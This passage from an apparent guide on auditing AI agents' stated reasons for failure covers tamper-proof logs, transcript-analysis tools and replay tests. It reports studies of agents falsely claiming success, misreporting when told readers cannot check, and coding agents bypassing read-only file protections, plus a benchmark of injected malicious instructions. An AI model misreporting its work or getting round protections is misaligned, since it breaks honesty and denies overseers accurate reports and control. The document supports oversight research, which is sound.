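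An operator can also ask the agent to close with a message under four headings: status, evidence, limitation and next action. When Zhu and colleagues tested this format, false claims of success fell from 22.8% to 0.8%, and the share of replies that scorers found useful rose from 75% to 99%. A plain instruction to be transparent reduced false claims only to 9.3%. The format seems a sensible default, partly because the evidence heading gives the auditor something specific to look for in the log. But every task in the test involved a failure, so nobody knows whether the format would also make agents report problems when the tools had worked. The scorers could often recognize the format, which may have influenced their scores. The tasks also left out cases of partial data, in which the agent has no failure to report.

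### Asking before the agent knows how it will be judged

The agent should give its reason before it learns the verdict or the auditor's planned test. Suppose the manager writes, "We're going to check whether the data service was really slow." The agent can then choose an excuse that the check doesn't cover, such as unclear instructions. It may do this without intending to deceive, because the message has made some explanations more prominent than others.

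The evidence for this precaution is indirect. Xu and colleagues found that agents misreport much more often when the prompt mentions a reward or states that the reader can't check. In the experiment described in the previous section, Gema and colleagues found that models tailor their answers to a user's preferences without recording the decision. Both studies suggest that information about the reader influences an agent's report, though neither examined excuses that someone later checked.

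Some agents can't avoid seeing the verdict on their attempts. In Reflexion, the model reads it before writing its lesson, so the lesson's diagnosis may come from the feedback. The operator can still have the agent write a closing message before it sees the verdict, and save both texts with timestamps. If the closing message blames the data service and the lesson blames the chart, the auditor can test both reasons. An agent can also attach a short reason to each command as it works, which gives the auditor a statement made before the outcome was known.

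### Letting the software write the log

An agent that misreports a failure to its manager could also misreport it in a log. The harness, the code that runs the model's tool calls and assembles its prompts, should therefore write the record and keep it where the agent can't change it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue for this in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, since a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They also cite a study that ran existing agent logs through an automatic monitor and found that the logs never included timestamps. Without timestamps, nobody could tell whether the reporting agent spent its afternoon on the time-out or the chart.

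Shah and Kathrotia's proposal, published in November 2026, goes beyond tool calls. They want the harness to make a record every time information moves between the agent's prompt, its session history, its long-term memory and the outside world. They identify eight such transfers, and three are especially relevant to excuses:

- **Compaction.** When the prompt gets too long, the software replaces older messages with a summary. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction methods kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. If a summary drops the five o'clock deadline, the reporting agent may spend the afternoon on its chart and later blame the time-out quite sincerely.
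- **Memory writes.** The agent stores a lesson. The record should link it to the messages it came from and state whether anything verified it.
- **Consolidation.** The software merges older memories, and a claim can lose its qualifications on the way. "One request timed out on Friday" might become "The data service is unreliable."

For each transfer, the harness would record the time, the input and output, the component that made the change and the checks it ran. The record holds digital fingerprints of the content and a pointer to the full text, which is stored separately. It also contains a fingerprint of the previous record, so altering or deleting an entry breaks the chain. Each record takes up about half a kilobyte. The full text takes up more, but an audit of excuses needs it because a fingerprint shows only whether a lesson has changed. Shah and Kathrotia add that the harness must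 keep the messages behind a memory for as long as the memory exists. For the reporting agent, that means keeping the log of the late Friday until someone deletes the lesson about Fridays.

Shah and Kathrotia tested the idea on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault. A log of tool calls alone revealed 17% of the faults, a standard tracing format revealed 23%, and the full transfer records revealed 98% with no false alarms. The transfer records also identified the step where the fault began in 98% of cases. The test favors the method, because the planted faults were of the kinds that the records are designed to reveal. The results are good evidence that ordinary logs lack information about memory and summaries, but much weaker evidence that the transfer records would explain a natural failure, in which several things may have gone wrong at once. The records also miss anything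 the agent does through a channel that the harness doesn't log.

### Tools for reading long logs

A complete log can be too long for a person to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a single research run in which an agent and its 79 sub-agents produced about 13 million tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one) and the software compacted the main agent's prompt eight times. Three current tools help with logs of this size, though they differ in how well they connect one episode to another.

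The UK government's AI Security Institute and the developer Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that searches transcripts with scanners, small programs that look for a text pattern or ask a language model a question. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation, the tool runs each scanner once per transcript and collects the results in tables. A scanner could therefore extract the stated reason from every failed episode, but the auditor would have to match it with later episodes separately. The institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* advises users to read some transcripts themselves before designing a scanner, and to check a sample of its results against known correct answers.

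Transect, which the institute released in October 2026, builds on Inspect Scout. It places an agent's activities, tool use, sub-agents and compactions on one timeline, with links back to the source. It can process several attempts at the same task together, producing a separate report for each and shared tables for all of them. Anyone auditing failures has to change a setting, because by default Transect picks the earliest successful attempt if there is one. The timeline counts the model's outputs rather than minutes, so anyone checking an excuse about lost time needs the timestamps in the original log. Pilditch and colleagues caution that repeated agreement between a model's labels doesn't make the labels correct.

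Docent, made by the research lab Transluce, comes closest to linking episodes. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a user can run database queries over a collection of runs, pass the selected runs to a language model, and compare a failed run with successful runs of the same task. If the records state when each request started and ended and when the report arrived, one query could list every Friday with both figures. All the episodes must be in the same collection, because a query can't search more than one.

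None of this documentation describes a built-in way to check an agent's stated reason against its later results, so the auditor has to set one up, for example by giving every episode an identifier and adding a field for the factor the agent blamed. Transluce warns that a language model asked to compare two logs is likely to come up with a difference even when there isn't a valid one, and recommends asking the model for data instead of asking it to confirm a hypothesis. For the late report, the auditor would ask how long the data request and the chart took each Friday, without asking whether the time-out was to blame.

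## Turning a reason into a prediction about later episodes

With a good log, an auditor can find out how long the data request and the chart took each Friday. Before looking, the auditor needs to rewrite the excuse as a prediction of what those times should be if the excuse is true.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* came first in the list, the model picked it in 30 of 30 tries, and the reason it gave was that the show was a big hit. If fame was the reason, the model should pick the show wherever it appears in the list. When the show came last, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 tries, which is about what random picking would give.

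### The four parts of a claim

An excuse is much easier to test as a claim with four parts. Here they are for "The report is late because the data service timed out":

| Part | What to write down | The late report |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The event or condition blamed, in terms specific enough to look for in a log | A request to the data service timed out on Friday afternoon |
| Duration | Whether the cause has ended, comes and goes, or persists | Unclear: the closing message mentions one time-out, but the stored lesson calls the service unreliable on Fridays |
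| Outcome without it | What would have happened otherwise | The report would have been in the folder by five |
| Promised change | Anything the agent says it will do differently | None in the message; the lesson says to request the figures on Thursday |

The third part matters most, because an agent can name a real event that made no difference. The report arrived at 5:40, so the excuse implies that the time-out delayed it by at least 40 minutes, including any work the agent had to repeat as a result. If the log shows a shorter delay, something else must have caused the rest.

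How long a cause of failure lasts determines what to expect next time. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the psychologist Bernard Weiner's theory, which classifies causes by whether they lie inside or outside the person, whether they persist, and whether the person could have acted otherwise. In one of Raj and colleagues' test items, a student fails to qualify for a math competition. If she failed because she struggles with the concepts, she'll probably fail again next year, but if she failed because none of the topics she had prepared came up, she may well qualify.

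When the agent leaves out part of its reason, the auditor can ask about it or write down each plausible reading and test them all. An auditor who chooses one reading without saying so may be tempted to choose the one that is easiest to refute.

The prediction for the late report might then be "On Fridays with a normal workload, when the data service answers the first request within a minute, the agent will file by five." It should include a limit on exceptions, such as no more than one late report in the next five such Fridays. The right limit depends on how often the agent is late for other reasons.

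Karvonen and colleagues use a stricter format that an auditor could copy. Each claim has a yes-or-no question about the behavior, the behavior's normal rate, a change to the conditions, and a prediction that the change will move the rate by at least 30 percentage points. They write the question before running any experiments and never reword it. For the reporting agent, the question would be whether a correct report is in the folder by five. If that normally happens on 60% of Fridays, the auditor might turn the excuse into a prediction of at least 90% when the service is quick.

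The auditor should also write down what a rival explanation predicts. In this case the rival is the chart:

| | Agent finishes the chart quickly | Agent rebuilds the chart many times |
|---|---|---|
| **Service is quick** | Both explanations predict an on-time report | Time-out explanation predicts on time, chart explanation predicts late |
| **Service times out** | Time-out explanation predicts late, chart explanation predicts on time | Both explanations predict a late report |

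Only the Fridays on which the predictions differ can tell the two explanations apart. Ten punctual Fridays with a quick service and a quick chart would fit the excuse and its rival equally well.

### Kelley's covariation model

The logic of this comparison comes from psychology. Harold Kelley, a social psychologist, summarized his work on how people explain events in *The processes of causal attribution* (1973). In his covariation model, people attribute an effect to whichever possible cause comes and goes with it. They rely on three kinds of information, which McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, varied in an experimental test of the theory. Suppose John laughs at a comedian:

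- **Consistency:** Does John laugh at this comedian on other nights?
- **Distinctiveness:** Does he laugh only at this comedian, or at others too?
- **Consensus:** Does the rest of the audience laugh?

Orvis, Cunningham and Kelley (1975), in *A closer examination of causal inference*, distinguish person, stimulus and circumstance causes. Suppose John laughs at a comedian. If he always laughs at this comedian, also laughs at others, and is the only one laughing, the cause is probably John (person). If he always laughs at this comedian but at no others, and everyone else laughs too, the cause is probably the comedian (stimulus). If he laughed only once, the cause may have been something about that night (circumstance).

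If the data service is to blame, the reporting agent should be late on most other Fridays when the service times out (consistency) but on time with tasks that don't use the service (distinctiveness). Other agents that use the service should also be late when it times out (consensus). If the agent is late on all kinds of tasks while other agents using the same service finish on time, the problem is more likely to be the agent.

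We can sometimes check consensus, meaning whether other agents also failed under similar conditions, without waiting for a later episode. If three other agents had a similar time-out that same afternoon and still met similar deadlines, the excuse looks weaker.

Kelley's model describes how people infer causes, but those inferences can be wrong. For example, time-outs might be most common in busy weeks, when the agent also has more figures to chart, so reports could be late because of the extra work rather than the time-outs. The psychologist Bertram Malle also criticized the model for not distinguishing intentional from unintentional behavior. An agent that withholds a report because the figures look wrong might miss the same deadlines as one that can't finish in time. An auditor needs the agent's notes as well as its results to tell the two apart.

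### One late Friday and Fridays in general

"The data service timed out" can support two claims. The one-episode claim is that the time-out made this report late. The general claim is that time-outs cause the agent's late reports, so it will file on time without them. If the agent misses the deadline on four of the next five Fridays even though the service responds quickly, the general claim is probably wrong.

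A time-out may have caused the first failure even if later failures happen without one. A commuter may be late on Monday because of a flat tire and on Tuesday because she overslept. Her oversleeping on Tuesday doesn't change why she was late on Monday. Still, if the agent is repeatedly late on Fridays without time-outs, it is less likely that it would have been on time on the first Friday without one, especially if its model, instructions and workload have stayed the same. Similarly, a run of on-time reports on Fridays without time-outs supports the general claim that time-outs make the agent late, but doesn't prove what delayed the original report.

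A single failure may also have more than one cause. Kelley distinguished cases where either of two causes is enough from cases where both are needed. If the chart and the time-out would each have made the report late on their own, the report would still have been late without the time-out, even though the time-out was a serious problem. If it took both delays to make the report late, the excuse that blames the time-out is true, but one that blamed the chart would be equally true. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a study of decision errors in agents, notes that recent research also stresses that one error can have several valid explanations.

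The auditor should therefore judge each claim separately. Four late reports on quick Fridays contradict the general claim, but the one-episode claim may remain untested unless the auditor can settle it with the log or a replay. Evidence against the general claim is enough for the operator to delete a lesson from the agent's memory, because the agent applies that lesson every week. To blame the data team for a particular late report, the operator needs evidence about that Friday.

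### What common reasons predict

The first nine rows of the table below apply this logic to common kinds of reason, and the tenth covers reasons too vague to test. The last column concerns general claims, except where it mentions the log of the failed episode.

| Reason | What the episode's log should show | What later episodes should show | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lasting outside obstacle:** "The service never has Friday's figures before six" | The obstacle blocks every reasonable attempt | Failures continue until someone removes the obstacle, and other agents have the same problem | Success while the obstacle remains, or equally frequent failures after its removal |
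| **Passing fault:** "The service timed out" | A fault that lasted long enough to explain the miss | Success in similar episodes without the fault | About as many failures without the fault as with it |
| **Bad luck:** "Two rare errors happened at once" | Unusual events that the agent didn't cause | Similar failures are rare and follow no pattern | Frequent failures, or failures that cluster under the same conditions |
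| **Missing information or permission:** "I couldn't open the returns folder" | A refused request or a missing input | Success once the agent has the access or information | The agent had it all along, or fails as often after getting it |
| **Lack of ability:** "I can't read scanned invoices" | Repeated attempts fail at the same step, although the tools work | The same model keeps failing at that step, even with more time | The same model completes an equally hard version without help |
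| **Lack of time or budget:** "I ran out of steps" | Useful work continued until the limit | Success with a higher limit or a smaller task | The agent stopped well before the limit, or fails as often with a higher one |
| **Unclear instructions:** "I thought 'this week' meant Monday to Thursday" | The wording allows the agent's reading, and the agent acted on it | Success with clearer wording; other agents also misread the original | The same mistake after clarification |
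| **Own error with a promised fix:** "I rebuilt the chart too often and will build it once" | The error, at a point where it could have caused the miss | The agent makes the promised change, and failures become rarer | The agent repeats the error, or makes the change and fails as often |
| **Deliberate choice:** "I held the report because the total looked wrong" | The concern appears before the decision, along with evidence for it | The agent makes the same choice when the same concern arises, but rarely otherwise | The agent files equally suspicious totals, or holds back sound ones |
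| **Too vague to test:** "There were technical issues" | Almost anything would fit | Almost anything would fit | Nothing, so the verdict is "untestable" |

A promised fix needs two checks, one for whether the agent kept its promise and one for whether its diagnosis was right. Suppose an agent says it was late because it kept rebuilding a chart, and promises to build it only once next time. If it rebuilds the chart six times the next Friday, it has broken its promise, but its diagnosis could still be right. If it builds the chart once and is still late, the diagnosis looks wrong.

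"The task was complex" and "I should have been more careful" are also too vague to test. Neither includes an event that an auditor could find in the log or a condition under which the agent should succeed. The auditor should mark the original reason as untestable and can then ask for a more specific one. If the agent replies that the template changed that morning, the auditor can test that claim but should record it as a second reason, given in response to a question.

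### Sorting reasons at scale

An operator with thousands of failed episodes needs a consistent way to assign each excuse to a row. Bogdanov and colleagues provide a useful model in their study of agents that gave up waiting for a larger reward. They sorted the reasons as follows:

1. Two researchers independently labeled 100 reasons and discussed their disagreements, which produced seven categories.
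2. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, assigned all 14,025 reasons to those categories. It could propose a new label if none fit.
3. The researchers checked 200 of the labels, including 25 from every category and 25 from the cases that didn't fit. Agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
4. They excluded the 245 reasons that were new or ambiguous, which left 13,780.

Besides impulse and cost-benefit reasoning, the categories were self-control or rules about what the agent should do (12.8%), fatigue (10.6%), other agents' behavior (2.5%), confusion about the task's rules (1.6%) and a special opportunity (0.8%). These categories suit a test of patience, so someone auditing late reports would need different ones, but could develop and check them in the same way.

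The study doesn't test the reasons against later episodes, but its results suggest that such a test would be worthwhile, because the reasons seem to partly reflect what sounds natural in a given setting. Agents that could see other agents' choices cited them in 5% of their reasons, and agents working alone cited fatigue more often (13.4% against 7.7%). Yet about 82% to 83% of agents held out in both settings. Assigned roles also had a large effect on the reasons. Agents playing a child blamed impulse 54% of the time, while those playing a senior cited costs and benefits 64% of the time.

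On average, craving appears to make agents more likely to give up. At each step, agents that the prompt described as craving the reward had about four times the odds of giving up as agents with no such description. But this average difference can't show that a particular agent that blamed craving gave up because of it.

### Scoring explanations by the predictions they allow

Several recent studies treat a model's explanation as a prediction. A reader sees the model's answer to one question and guesses, with and without the explanation, how the model will answer a related one. If the explanation identifies what drove the first answer, it should make the guess more accurate.

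In February 2026, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models answered yes-or-no questions based on records, such as whether a patient with a given age, blood pressure and type of chest pain has heart disease. Each related question came from another record in the same dataset that differed in at most two features. A panel of five models, including some of the 18, did the guessing, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

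gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains between 11% and 37%. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced a model's own explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The average gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by less for the other four families.

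Some explanations were badly misleading. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five guessers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

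Explanations may help people less than these numbers indicate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct guesses in 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. An operator may therefore find an agent's excuse convincing even if it barely helps them predict what the agent will do next.

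Models acting as judges gained much more in the same study, about 31 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Part of this gain may come from a greater willingness to guess, since the judges first had to decide whether they could infer an answer. The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. They helped less when the new question changed a condition they hadn't mentioned, and a persuasive but irrelevant detail could turn a correct guess into a wrong one.

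Karvonen and colleagues reported the least encouraging results for explanations in August 2026, in a study of unexpected behavior in mostly real conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was wrong about what a function called randomNum(max, min) would return. An investigating model tested whether the names were the cause by changing "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and running the question again. The error rate fell from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30. The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and used the results to test explanations. None of five reader models did better with explanations from two untrained Qwen models than with the conversation alone.

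The researchers trained the two Qwen models on a narrower task, which was to read their own conversations and say whether a specific change would alter their behavior. The smaller model trained on about 37,000 examples and the larger on about 40,000. Both improved substantially on new cases and came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations. They also improved on planted hints, which weren't in the training data. Before training, Qwen3-8B nearly always said that removing a user's opinion would change its answer. Afterward, it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was false.

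The full explanations that the models were trained to write helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they made specific, confident claims that were often wrong. A different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behavior equally well, so there was no sign that training had given the first model special access to its own workings. An operator with one agent that runs weekly can't realistically collect tens of thousands of experiments, so testing the excuse directly makes more sense.

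### Asking what would have changed the outcome

An auditor might try to get a prediction by asking the agent directly, "What would have had to be different for you to file on time?" Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked seven models a similar question about simple yes-or-no decisions in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (September 2025). One task was to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected each model's answer for every possible combination of inputs, so they knew exactly which changes would reverse it.

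When the models could suggest any change, their suggestions reversed the answer 97% of the time on the income task, but the changes were usually far larger than necessary. When asked how a house would need to differ to be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house allowed, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. Success on the income task fell to 36% when the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work. This was because the models usually changed too little.

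An agent could answer a question about its late report in two equally unhelpful ways. It could say "If every tool had worked perfectly and I'd had another day", which is probably true but doesn't help explain the time-out. Or it could give a precise answer that could easily be wrong, such as "If the service had answered one minute sooner". In a sample of 30 reasoning traces, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly tried to predict its own behavior. Telling the model to do so on the house-price task raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

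Larger models may do better on some tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own judgment of it, such as whether a movie review was positive. The success rate was 12 percentage points higher with each doubling of model size. Asking the models to identify their key reasons before editing made the edits look more like human explanations, but did not consistently make them more successful. Similarly, a prompt that makes an agent's excuses more convincing may not make them more accurate.

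### Why the results differ

These studies partly disagree because they test different abilities. Someone who learns that a model relied mainly on a patient's age can better guess its answer for a much older patient. The model may still be unable to identify the age at which its answer would change, which is what the September 2025 test required. Replacing "terrible" with "great" in a movie review is also easier than finding an exact boundary, so larger models could improve at the first task without mastering the second.

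The two studies also examined different behavior, which Karvonen and colleagues suggest may explain why they found no gain where Mayne, Kang and colleagues found one. A decision about a patient involves a short list of features, and an explanation can mention the important ones. An odd mistake in a long conversation has many possible causes, and the explanation may not address the one that the researchers change. The long conversation also gives a strong reader a lot of information before seeing any explanation, which leaves less room for the explanation to improve the reader's predictions.

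An agent's excuse for a missed goal is probably more like the odd mistakes, because the agent's log is long, several things may have gone wrong, and the result being explained is unusual. That is a reason to expect less from excuses than the February results suggest. However, none of these studies tested agents' excuses for missed goals or followed an agent through later episodes. They changed a question or prompt and observed the new answer.

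An operator with enough failures could measure whether the agent's excuses help predict later episodes. Before a batch of these episodes, one person would predict the results from the logs alone, and another would use both the logs and the excuses. If the excuses don't improve the predictions, the operator has little reason to let them guide the agent's future work.

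## Comparing later episodes and weighing the result

Once the prediction is written down, the auditor needs later Fridays to test it on. One late report on a quick Friday is weak evidence, because an agent often passes a task on one attempt and fails it on another by chance. The auditor must then choose comparable episodes and work out how strongly their results count for or against the excuse.

### Choosing matched episodes

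A matched episode should involve the same kind of task, model version, instructions, tools and memory as the failed one. The auditor needs some episodes with the cause the agent named and some without it. Suppose the agent is late on three of five Fridays when the data service does not time out. If it is also late on three of five Fridays with time-outs, the time-outs seem to make no difference. If it is late on all five Fridays with time-outs, they probably cause some of the lateness, although something else must also be making the agent late.

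Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, used about the closest match possible. The data came from 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times. Lee compared a model's successful attempts at a task with its own failed attempts at the same task, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty could explain the difference. No two Fridays match that closely, so the auditor has to decide which differences to accept, and should do so before seeing which reports were late. The rules for the late report might be:

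- Use the next ten Fridays with between 200 and 300 orders.
- Call a Friday quick if the service answers the first request within a minute, and slow if any request times out.
- Leave out a Friday only if the company changes the deadline or the sales database is down.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, took more precautions than most auditors will need. They used a hash to pick one task, effectively at random, from each of 70 families, and decided in advance that at least 50 had to be usable (65 were). They also allowed a verdict of "unresolved", and didn't treat a result that narrowly missed its threshold as weak support.

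The auditor shouldn't match Fridays on anything the time-out could change. A time-out may leave the agent less time for the chart, so comparing only Fridays when it spent the same time on the chart could hide part of the time-out's effect. Choosing episodes by their outcome causes a similar problem. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports how much agents' scores vary both for all runs and for genuine attempts only, because picking out the genuine attempts depends on the scores and can bias the estimate.

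How often the blamed cause occurs overall also matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined which channel carried the malicious instructions that led agents to take unsafe actions in a security benchmark. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried 84.6% of the labeled tasks, so the first figure mostly reflects the benchmark's mix of tasks. Similarly, if the data service times out on four of every five Fridays, a time-out before four of every five late reports is no evidence against the service.

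### Waiting, removing the obstacle, or asking another agent

The easiest test is to wait for quick and slow Fridays to occur. It is also the weakest, because it can't separate the effect of time-outs from the effect of extra work in busy weeks.

Removing the obstacle gives better evidence. The operator could toss a coin each Friday and, on heads, give the agent a local copy of the week's figures so that it doesn't need the data service. Over enough weeks, busy Fridays will tend to be split about evenly between the two groups.

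Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, automated a test of this kind. A model reads the log of a failed run and suggests what went wrong. The system rewrites the instruction or plan at that point and lets the agents continue from there three times. It then classifies the explanation:

- **Validated:** at least two of the three runs succeed.
- **Partially validated:** fewer than two succeed, but at least two carry out the change and get at least a fifth further through the task.
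- **Refuted:** fewer than two succeed, and at least two carry out the change without getting that much further.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else.

Of 234 explanations, the system validated 49, partially validated 16 and refuted 46. The other 123 were inconclusive, often because the agents never carried out the change. In one case, the system told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen. An auditor would have to mark such an excuse "not yet tested". The same could happen with the late report if the agent ignores the local copy and queries the data service, so the auditor should check the log before counting that Friday as a test.

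A success after the change is also ambiguous. As with requesting the figures on Thursday, the local copy may just save the agent time. *ReplayRCA* gives the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund would fix the run.

The operator can also give the same task, with the same slow service, to another agent or a person. *ReplayRCA* includes a similar comparison, although nobody asked the agents for excuses. Qwen 3.8 Flash passed 92% of 70 simulated refund tasks on the first attempt, and only three of its failures were systematic, meaning it failed at least two of three attempts. The same procedure found 21 stable failures by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the first 20 tasks. If DeepSeek had said that the tools made the job impossible, Qwen's results would have contradicted that claim.

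Another agent's success only shows that someone can get past the obstacle. A weaker agent may still fail because of it, and a person may have access that the agent lacks. The test works best for excuses that would apply to anyone. Agents have used it on one another's computers in a case described later.

### What a replay needs as a control

Replaying the failed episode keeps more conditions the same than other comparisons do, but it needs a control because the agent may succeed on a replay even when nothing is changed. *ReplayRCA* selected 62 failures that rarely went away when replayed from an early step. In its placebo runs, which restarted those episodes from a random step and left the agent's action unchanged, the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time. The starting step also mattered. In one run, the agent recovered in three of five unchanged replays from step 42 but in only one of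 five from step 43.

For the late report, the auditor should replay the afternoon from the same point several times with the time-out and several times without it. If three of five replays without the time-out finish by five o'clock, that supports the excuse only if clearly fewer finish on time with the time-out. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) likewise reruns a step many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. So far its tests use only synthetic cases with known causes.

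DoVer's rule doesn't compare results with unchanged reruns. If an agent had a 27.7% chance of recovering by luck, at least two of three runs would succeed about 19% of the time, and DoVer would validate a worthless explanation. This risk is much smaller on harder tasks. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reran 536 failed web tasks up to three times each without guidance, and only 6.9% ever succeeded.

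### Restoring the environment as well as the conversation

An agent's history is its record of what it did and what its tools returned. An auditor might try to replay the late report without the time-out by editing one line of this history to show that the figures arrived. If the figures aren't on the disk, the agent may rely on a file that doesn't exist and finish late because of the edit, which would make a true excuse look false.

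Pakhomov and colleagues measured how much such mismatches matter, in a study from November 2026. They used AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, and stopped agents just after they had written something to a database. The history then showed either the original receipt, which reported success, or a substitute that reported failure. Independently, the researchers either kept the change in the database or undid it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there, in 1,040 runs over 65 families of tasks. The table gives the share of runs that completed the whole task:

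| | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Change is missing from the database** | 28% | 45% |
| **Change is in the database** | 49% | 38% |

Agents did better when the history was true. A false report of failure also led to duplicates. In tasks where the agent had already added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt.

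In a second experiment, an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning task, and 50% of its next few entries were correct. When the history was rewritten to show the right value, while the environment still held the wrong one, that share fell to 44%. When the mistake was left visible and a truthful note gave the right value, the share rose to 66%, compared with 51% for a neutral note of the same length.

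The AppWorld receipts differed in wording as well as truth. Only the failure receipt included an explicit statement that no data had changed, which may explain part of the result. When the researchers extended the test to eight models, the effect of the receipt clearly depended on the database in only six. The results are still good evidence that a replay with an edited history and an unedited environment can mislead.

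Starting the replay just before the data request, as described earlier, avoids the problem because the history then contains no time-out to remove. Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the related point that measuring the total effect of an event that changed the environment requires either starting before the event or changing the history and the environment together.

The auditor also has to decide how exact the restored state must be. Liu and Lu (2026, *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed AppWorld runs and compared the printed output, database changes and final verdict with the originals. With the recorded settings, 42 runs matched on all three. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 did. Most of the mismatches that this reset removed were small differences in text about when a login expired. Without comparing printed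 output, 66 runs matched before the reset was added and 70 matched with it.

A difference between replays can look harmless and still matter later. In one of Liu and Lu's cases, two replays had the same output, database and verdict, but one was using a new login while the other had reused its first. After a test program logged out, the first login still worked in one replay and failed in the other. That difference could decide the result when checking an excuse about being locked out.

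Live services can still respond differently during a replay. Luan and colleagues replayed a run in which Wikipedia had answered a request, and this time the site refused it. Anyone replaying the late report should therefore use a recorded or simulated data service.

### Building a new test from a real log

If a full replay isn't possible, the auditor can turn the log into a new test. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, published in November, describe how. They wanted to know whether coding agents overstep what users ask for:

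1. They took 100 real coding sessions from a public dataset.
2. They wrote a short scenario, such as one in which the agent has to edit a file but finds that it is read-only.
3. A model chose a natural point at which to cut each session.
4. An auditor model continued the session from the cut, writing the user's messages and the tools' results, while the agent under test wrote its own replies.
5. Judges read the whole transcript but scored only what the agent did after the cut.

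These tests are hard to recognize as tests because their openings come from real sessions. A judge compared each test transcript with other real sessions and picked the test as more realistic 42% of the time. The sessions that supplied the openings were picked 43% of the time, and scenarios that the auditor model wrote from scratch were picked 29% of the time. In 900 audits, no agent stated outright that it was being tested, but five said they suspected it.

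One result shows how the method could test the excuse that instructions were unclear. When a file was read-only, the three agents got around the protection in 87% to 94% of audits. An agent could reasonably say it mistook the protection for a broken setting. Lim and Neo repeated the audits with a written rule against editing read-only files, and GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely. Kimi K3 still got around the protection in 13 of 100 audits, so the excuse would not explain all of its behavior.

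For the late report, the auditor could cut the log just before the data request, write a continuation in which the service answers promptly, and see whether the agent still keeps rebuilding the chart. This wouldn't show whether the report would have arrived by five, because a model would be writing the tool results and no real time would pass in the data service. The auditor should let the agent continue its own log, because the agents in Lim and Neo's study were continuing sessions that another model had started, which may have affected their behavior. The auditor should also check that the test situation came up, since some of Lim and Neo's agents never came across the credentials they were supposed to be tempted to misuse.

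### Why one repeat failure proves little

Identical attempts often end differently. In February 2026, Lee reported that 515 of 2,286 model-task combinations (22.5%) had mixed outcomes over three identical runs, while 1,485 failed every time and 286 succeeded every time. If an agent fails a task in the mixed group again, it may only have been unlucky twice.

Agents also vary in the actions they take when they repeat a task. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, also reported in February, Mehta (2026) had three models answer 100 hard questions ten times each. The models could only search for documents, read them and submit an answer. Depending on the model, ten attempts at the same question produced an average of 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions. All ten answers were correct for 58% of the questions, and fewer than half were correct for 22%.

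Setting a model's temperature (which controls the randomness of its word choices) to zero doesn't solve this. Doing so lowered the average for one of Mehta's models from 4.2 sequences to 2.2, on a smaller set of 20 questions. Luan and colleagues used a 2026 model at temperature zero throughout and reran 54 successful runs three times each. At least one rerun failed for 39 of the 54.

Reruns of Luan and colleagues' failed runs reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, and all three reruns did so in only 41% of cases. Very few reruns succeeded, so most of those that didn't reproduce the original failure must have failed in a new way. A late report on a quick Friday may also have a new cause, so the auditor should read its log before treating it as a repeat of the first failure.

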